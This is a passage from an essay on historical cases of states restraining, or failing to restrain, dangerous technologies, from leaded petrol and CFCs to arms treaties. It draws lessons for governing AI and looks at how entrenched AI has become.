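| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2018, instructions to pilots | March 2019 | Four and a half months |

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

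In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill after handling the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. New York City banned the fuel, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee examined drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study as more people used the fuel. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

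The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new limits on other pollutants. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, which made it much harder to argue that the lead in exhaust fumes didn't matter. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

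British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of a 2001 European Environment Agency study of hazards that governments were slow to control, says doctors could have monitored workers' health with the methods of the time, but nobody did so systematically. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, after a government survey found lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers it examined. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another cancer, in 1960. Britain allowed white asbestos, the most common type, until 1999. The United States banned it only in 2024, and Russia, China and India still use it. The consequences include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

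These two cases are hard for the optimists to explain, because most of the victims lived in the countries that allowed the products. But the harm was slow and hard to trace, while the companies profited immediately. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos fibres, and no parent could tell that lead had made their child less intelligent. Officials who allowed leaded petrol in 1926 could plausibly say that they had looked for harm among drivers and found none. Those who allowed white asbestos in the 1970s had no such excuse, although many believed that stricter dust limits would make it safe enough.

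### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they weren't flammable or poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency points out that nobody had realized such damage was possible until then. It adds that there were other reasons for caution, because the chemicals were new, spread everywhere and lasted for many years, so any problem would take a long time to go away.

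The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but the chemical industry held off wider regulation until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

The Option Space, a newsletter that compared this treaty with the responses to other crises, argues that the ozone hole led to action only because people had already prepared the solutions. The UN Environment Programme had been organising talks for years. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, came to support regulation because it expected to sell substitutes. Most weren't yet on the market in 1987, and they cost more than CFCs, so DuPont needed a law to create demand.

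The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later stop exporting to them, so a country that hoped to profit from everyone else's restraint would lose most of its customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still held out until members created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay for the switch. Both joined within the next two years.

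The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened it as evidence grew and substitutes improved. According to The Option Space, the world has now phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

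The ozone treaty shows that rival states can give up a profitable technology because it harms everyone. However, an American government analysis at the time found that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country cut them. The United States was therefore close to the 30 percent game in the worked example, where a state holds back whatever its rival does. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed unexplained CFC emissions in air samples and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

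### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty reading from one sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots instructions for handling the problem. In December its analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the fault, the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

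A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. US airlines could not fly it again until late 2020, after Boeing had changed it.

Regulators could act quickly because the deaths were sudden and pointed to one company's product. Grounding the aircraft was also a smaller decision than giving up a type of technology, because airlines had other aircraft and a grounding is easy to reverse. Even so, the FAA had estimated the danger and accepted it for three months. The United States, where the aircraft was built, was also among the last countries to ground it, as the sceptics would predict, though American officials said they had been waiting for data linking the two crashes.

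### Why action usually came late

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections of such histories under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, and the 2013 volume adds leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and others. In many of the first volume's cases, adequate information about the hazard existed long before regulators acted decisively, but it did not reach the officials in charge or they discounted it.

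Officials also took reassurance from assumptions that nobody had tested. British scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Researchers didn't begin testing this until 1989, and they eventually found that cows could pass it on. A favoured explanation for the outbreak was that cattle had caught a related disease from sheep, but experiments on whether they could catch it didn't begin until 1996. Meanwhile, the government kept telling the public that there was no evidence of harm.

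Better research would help with failures like that, but it would not always have been enough. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the first volume, according to which a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. This supports the sceptics, since it describes governments that had been told about the harm and allowed it to continue. But the agency chose its cases because governments had acted late, so the cases can't show how often governments act in time.

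A study of late action may also overlook cases where regulators acted against a danger that did not exist. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none they considered suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had restricted something and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. The four cases that qualified were the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

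An article on the Cambridge Network website objected that the "high confidence" standard was the researchers' own subjective judgement. Their definition is demanding, but even if every unsettled case turned out to be a false alarm, the total would rise only from 4 to about 33 of the 88. However, the list came from critics' complaints, not from a sample of everything regulators had restricted, so neither figure measures how often caution is a mistake. Hansen and Tickner also put cases where reducing one risk increased another in a separate category, so a restriction could do more harm than good without being counted among the four false alarms.

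### Holding back before the harm

The AI Impacts project on resisted technologies looks at restraint that came much earlier in a technology's development. One case is geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which a large country could afford.

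Until 2006, scientists treated even publishing on solar geoengineering as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay that took the idea seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor research remained very difficult, and opponents blocked both of the spraying experiments that researchers proposed between 2010 and 2023. As a result, researchers could not collect the safety evidence that governments required before they would use the technology.

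AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because their communities are small and politicians tend to defer to what looks like the official scientific view. That influence can also weaken restraint, as Crutzen's essay on geoengineering did. In 2025 a British government research agency agreed to fund small outdoor geoengineering experiments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) described growing interest in using the technology as an emergency remedy for climate change.

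Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, can show within about two months whether a vaccine works. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The harm from not holding one earlier is very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that vaccines arriving two months earlier would have prevented about 20,000 or 100,000 American deaths, depending on the method used. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates the time saved at one to eight months.

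AI Impacts attributes much of the caution to the incentives of ethics boards, which get blamed if they approve a study that goes wrong but get little credit when research succeeds and don't share in a company's profits. Competition between countries didn't remove this caution. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Russia and China had looser rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the West did not copy them.

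Both cases suggest that social norms can restrain people when a lot of money is at stake. AI Impacts expects that a drug company would have lost its standing among doctors, and perhaps gone out of business, if it had infected volunteers against the rules. But norms often hold only in some places, and governments may break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether any decision-maker could have captured the benefits. Geoengineering might gain the world trillions of dollars a year, but AI Impacts puts a single large country's net gain at around $10 billion. In its case study of challenge trials, it estimates that an earlier vaccine would have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions in extra profit, but in its later summary it doubts this because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly. It also says in the summary that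 it is unclear whether the real temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

If one country cooled the planet, many of its rivals would benefit too, so geoengineering is a poor guide to how states would behave in a military rivalry.

### Genome editing and mirror life

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of national policies found 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for such work.

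Opposition to embryo editing was under more pressure as 2026 began. Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy had called in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium, but later that year the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study the technique. The company said it would not go ahead unless research showed embryo editing to be safe. No country had clearly authorised the technique's use. Restraint will be harder to maintain as methods become safer, because much of the present opposition rests on the risk of accidental damage to a child's genes. Parents might then want the technology, and governments might worry about losing patients and companies to countries that allowed it.

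Mirror life would be a danger to far more people. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Bacteria, for example, build their proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned of this in the journal *Science* and argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that doing so would be safe.

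A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a moratorium on mirror life in 2025. At the start of 2026, no treaty on mirror life was in force, and most of the restraint still came from scientists and research funders. Researchers agreed more readily on restricting the finished organism than on restricting the steps towards it, because individual mirror molecules do not reproduce and may make useful, long-lasting drugs.

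Of the precedents so far, mirror life comes closest to the standard for loss of control, because the feared harm threatens everyone and scientists called a halt before anyone had built a mirror organism. But it is a weak test of whether states would hold back. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and it would offer few benefits beyond those of mirror molecules made by chemists. No government has yet had to refuse to create one while believing that a rival was about to succeed. If that happened, one laboratory that defied the halt might be enough to cause the disaster.

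### When caution costs lives

Nuclear power is the clearest of these cases of governments themselves rejecting a technology that worked. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its last reactors by 1990. In 2011, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided the same year to phase out its reactors, which had produced about a fifth of its electricity, and closed the last in April 2023.

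The objection is that this caution was a mistake. A study cited in AI Impacts' nuclear case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), found that closing roughly half of Germany's reactors led to more burning of fossil fuels, which caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion in climate damage. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents came to $0.2 billion.

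The figures for the United States are larger but less certain. AI Impacts estimates that if nuclear plants had replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would have saved about 20,000 lives each year. The calculation uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved about 2,000 lives a year. The United States never decided to give up nuclear power. Safety rules multiplied, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies stopped ordering them. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators just had no reason to care about the cost.

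Defenders of the phase-outs can answer that averages understate the danger of a rare, very large accident, and that Germany could have avoided most of the deaths by closing coal plants first. The second point is fair, but Germany did not close them first. The objection is largely right about Germany, though it doesn't count against the claim that states can hold back. Germany and Italy gave up something valuable, and France's reliance on reactors for about 70 percent of its electricity did not force them to reconsider. They could do without nuclear power because they had other fuels and could buy electricity from their neighbours.

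These cases show that governments can hold back technologies, but not that they choose the right ones. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power within months of the Fukushima accident, although Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation from it. Coal kills far more people, a few at a time, and German law allows power stations to burn it until 2038.

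## When has restraint failed or been reversed?

Germany could close its reactors without fearing that an enemy would exploit the decision, but governments that limit their weapons do fear this. That fear has prevented or ended agreements that once had wide support. These failures are the sceptics' best cases, because the governments knew what the weapons did.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some influential Americans wanted to give them up. A State Department committee drew up a plan with help from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The committee did not think inspectors alone could prevent cheating, so it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's bomb material and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries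 so that no single country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the plan also relied on "denatured" fuel that would work in power stations but not in bombs. Experts at the time wrongly believed they could make such fuel.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch toughened it so that countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent this. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted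 in Williams 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Each country would punish its own offenders.

Each plan left one side exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information first, after which the United States could still walk away. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Inspection was also a risk for the Soviet Union, because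 inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would have learned where American bombs should be aimed if war came.

Stalin probably did not want an agreement at all. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. But he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

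Many American officials were half-hearted too, because they thought their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry could not come close to matching the project. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the following year. Two senior American science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

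In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. The number of atomic bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Success might have required a different Soviet leader, or two countries equal in military power. More hopefully, they also conclude that a frightening new technology can make a government adopt proposals it would normally dismiss as naive. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch's circle wanted a deal only if the United States had to give up little, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for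 propaganda.

Later agreements succeeded by attempting less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Hatz (2025), reviewing research that compares AI with nuclear technology, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

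The failure of the Baruch Plan is strong evidence for the sceptics, since both governments had seen what happened to Hiroshima and both went on to build more bombs. But neither government thought its own bombs would destroy it. Both feared a war, and each expected its bombs to help prevent one. The case is therefore little evidence of what leaders would do if they believed a technology would kill them as soon as they built it.

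### The rules for submarines

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant and passenger ships without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. The other naval powers wanted to keep theirs, but an American advisory committee assured the conference that the public would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare.

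Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was close by. The rule had no expiry date. Eleven countries, including the United States and Japan, restated it in November 1936, and by July 1938 another 37, including Germany, had joined them, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament.

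The rule lasted less than seven weeks of war in the Atlantic. Germany at first included it in its submarine commanders' instructions. Britain had its merchant ships report the position of any submarine they saw, and on 1 October 1939 announced that it had told them to ram submarines if possible. By 17 October Germany had ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, as Mallison and Mallison recount in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*.

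The United States abandoned the rule on its first day at war. About four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the head of the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The navy had planned this policy before the attack, so anger at the attack can't explain it. Morgan (2016), reviewing Joel Holwitt's history *Execute Against Japan*, quotes an earlier historian's explanation that submarines were the only American naval weapon able to reach across the Pacific at the time. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

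In 1935 Lieutenant Hyman Rickover, who later created the American nuclear submarine fleet, argued in a naval journal that the rule was impractical and that navies would have to abandon it, according to the Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct*. A submarine had no room for prisoners, and it gave up its main protection when it surfaced to stop a ship. Yet the American navy had taken the rule seriously in peacetime. According to another review of Holwitt's book (Wisecup, 2010), many submarine commanders had expected the enemy to hunt them down as criminals if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning.

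After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule. It did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that his own submarines did the same. The judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, also cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the waters between Denmark and Norway. New Zealand's treaty register still lists the rule as in force.

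Mallison and Mallison defend the navies, arguing that armed merchant ships that sailed in convoys and reported submarine sightings were effectively warships, so attacking them without warning was lawful. This is a reasonable point about 1941, but merchant ships had also carried guns and sailed in convoys in the First World War, and the governments that wrote the rule knew it. They had banned the most valuable use of the submarine. Keeping that promise required no sacrifice until there was a war, so the years from 1930 to 1939 are poor evidence of restraint.

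### The naval treaties

The naval powers had more success in limiting battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They limited new ones to 35,000 tons each and capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The cap was 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 315,000 for Japan. Japan had asked for a higher share, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would accept 60 percent of the American total.

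Governments signed the naval treaties mainly to save money and avoid an arms race, not because they thought battleships endangered the countries that owned them. The treaties are therefore better evidence of how long agreements last than of whether states will hold back a technology they fear.

The navies soon competed in whatever the treaty did not limit. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so they built cruisers of exactly that size until the London treaty of 1930 restricted the American, British and Japanese totals. Some countries also lied. The treaties had no inspectors and relied on the figures governments declared. Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, which British officers worked out in 1936 when one of the ships docked at Gibraltar for repairs. Japan declared 8,500 tons for a class of cruisers that were much heavier, and designed them to take bigger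 guns later.

The system survived this cheating and ended when Japan withdrew. Many Japanese officers resented the 60 percent ratio, and their influence grew after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States had meanwhile signed a new treaty that let them build larger ships if others did, and they soon used that clause.

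### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines, which can kill civilians for decades after a war ends. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Two weeks later Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced that it also planned to leave.

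Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not safely give up an effective means of defence.

| Country | Weapon | Formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
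| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Ottawa Convention requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a country that is at war when that period ends remains a member until the war is over. A government that expects an invasion therefore has a reason to leave early. Ukraine, a member since 2005, was already at war when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention does not provide for suspension.

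These withdrawals meet the sceptics' standard better than most of the earlier cases. The governments knew what mines did to civilians, and they were preparing to lay them on their own territory. But a state can leave a treaty without using the weapon, and Finnish ministers said they would store mines in peacetime, not lay them. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it chose to stay in the convention. The Russian threat therefore did not force every neighbour to leave, although Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

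### The end of New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would respect the limits.

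In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two countries did not formally agree to this, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal and said he wanted experts to work on a new, modernised one. American officials also wanted any future agreement to include China, whose arsenal was much smaller but growing quickly. China refused to take part. The week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

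If both countries do this, the restraint will have continued after the treaty ended. But each now has to assess the other's warheads using satellites and other intelligence, without inspections or exchanges of data. Both have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles.

### Why the limits broke

| Limit | How long it held | What put it under strain |
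|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never began | Distrust, and a Soviet programme already under way |
| Submarine rules | Less than seven weeks of war for Germany, and hours for the United States | War |
| Battleship limits | Almost 15 years | Japan's ambitions, and its resentment of the ratio |
| Landmine ban in the five countries that left | About 13 to 22 years | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| New START | 15 years | War in Ukraine, and China's growing arsenal |

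The limits broke when states came to think they were more likely to have to fight. All these weapons were useful, but neither that alone nor a rival's absence from the treaty explains the timing. Landmines could have slowed a Russian invasion just as well in 2012, when Finland joined the ban. Russia had never joined the landmine convention, and its neighbours lived with that until it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

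States don't abandon every limit under the risk of war, though. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain abandoned the submarine rules but did not use poison gas against each other. One difference is that submarine warfare did not hurt both sides equally. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, and Japan far more than the United States, so the countries that gained most from sinking merchant ships had less to fear from retaliation. If either side used gas, it could expect to suffer about as much as it inflicted.

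Cheating mattered less than one might expect. The naval treaties survived it for years, because a cruiser that was 1,500 tons too heavy could not decide a war. A hidden atomic bomb might have decided one in 1946, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept a plan that depended on trusting the other. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an exception, since it was enormous and stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades.

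Optimists can reply that a limit can be worth having even if it doesn't last. The battleship treaties saved their members a great deal of money for more than a decade. Members of the landmine convention destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about 160 countries stayed in when five left. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80 percent since 1986, when it peaked, partly because of the treaties that preceded New START, and the warheads that had been removed did not reappear when New START expired. A list of broken agreements also leaves out the ones that held, just as Maas's list of abandoned technologies leaves out those that states built.

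This reply is right about the weapons above, because each year without them prevented some harm or saved some money. It is weaker for a technology that might do irreversible damage the first time a state deployed it. Delaying such a technology helps only if people use the time to make it safer or to reach a more durable agreement. The naval powers did neither, since they kept improving the aircraft that would later sink battleships, and when the limits on battleships lapsed they had no agreement that Japan would accept. The eighty-year delay that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind is nearly four times the 22 years that Lithuania kept the landmine ban.

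## Would the harm be recognised in time?

The countries that left the landmine ban knew what mines do to people. Anyone who says that states would hold back an AI technology "if it turned out to be harmful" assumes that governments will learn as much about its harms while they can still act.

In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why harm is often recognised too late, a problem he called the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, a government could restrict it fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to restrict. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses rely on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a technology attracts people with an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct controls.

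The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Yandell Henderson correctly warned about leaded petrol almost as soon as it went on sale. But officials at the time had no easy way to tell a good warning from a bad one, and many early warnings about technology have been bad. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI ethics* cites predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. Governments can also remove a technology after it is entrenched, as they eventually did with leaded petrol and CFCs.

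### How entrenched AI already is

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 100 million three years earlier. More than 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had begun selling agents that read a customer's email, sign in to websites and make purchases once the customer confirms them. People who delegate these tasks to an agent would find it harder to give up than a chatbot they consult now and then.

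Businesses are adopting AI even faster. Anthropic's revenue reached almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers who had brought the company at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing. If a government stopped it from selling its models, Anthropic would have much less income to meet those commitments, and its shareholders, suppliers and lenders would all have reason to object.

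These figures measure use rather than dependence. A business can often switch from one company's model to another's, so suspending a single faulty model might cause no more disruption than grounding the 737 MAX did. Withdrawing every model above some level of capability would be much harder, because customers would have no equivalent to switch to.

Collingridge's remedy was to stop relying on prediction and make decisions that can be reversed. For AI, this might mean that a hospital keeps enough trained staff to work without it, or that an army keeps its old procedures in use. But some decisions can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies.

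### The hope for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot to make governments act. They argue that the danger seems abstract, even like science fiction, and that politicians will take it seriously once an AI system has done visible damage.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when three conditions are met together: officials can no longer ignore a problem, a workable solution is ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. He called such a moment a policy window. A warning shot makes the problem impossible to ignore and may change the politics, but somebody must already have prepared a solution.

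The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened such a window without any disaster. Several governments set up institutes to test AI models, but the Bletchley Park declaration was not binding. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the window had been too small for everything people tried to push through it.

### What earlier disasters led to

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry created its own inspection body. Foreign governments studied the accident and changed some of their practices. They did not negotiate a treaty, because the accident had exposed problems that each country could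 fix itself.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can help each other afterwards.

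Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's other three reactors by the end of 1987, and Ukraine ran the last of them until 2000. Italy chose to give up nuclear power after the accident. Chernobyl shows that a disaster can quickly produce treaties between rivals, but these treaties were about handling the next accident.

In March 2011, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan. The accident received the top severity rating, the same as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the contamination fell on Japan or the Pacific Ocean, and the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance.

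COVID-19 harmed every country, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States, included no means of enforcing it, and postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Governments also disagreed about whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory. Scientists developed vaccines quickly, but rich countries bought a disproportionate share of the doses.

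| Event | Did serious harm cross borders? | Was the cause clear? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, once Sweden had detected it | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Not much | Yes | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes, everywhere | No | A treaty with no means of enforcement |

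Together with the ozone treaty, these cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock.

- Existing institutions: a body with technical expertise can bring governments together. The Soviet Union already belonged to the atomic energy agency, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new forum.
- Clear attribution: governments agree on what caused the harm.
- Harm across borders: several countries suffer, so each of them has a stake in preventing a repeat.
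- Aligned politics: the most important governments expect to gain from an agreement, or at least not to lose by it.
- Available solutions: experts have already worked out what to do, and countries can afford it.

This list rests on very little evidence. Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases also come from a small group of well-documented ones that people often mention in debates about AI. Their outcomes do vary, but anyone who judges whether the politics were "aligned" already knows whether a treaty followed, which could bias the judgment.

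In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examined a mostly different set of crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They too found that governments respond best through existing institutions. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries had the powers and expertise to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues also stress how leaders describe an event, because they can present the same accident as one company's blunder or as a threat to everybody. They warn that the opportunity to act passes as attention moves elsewhere.

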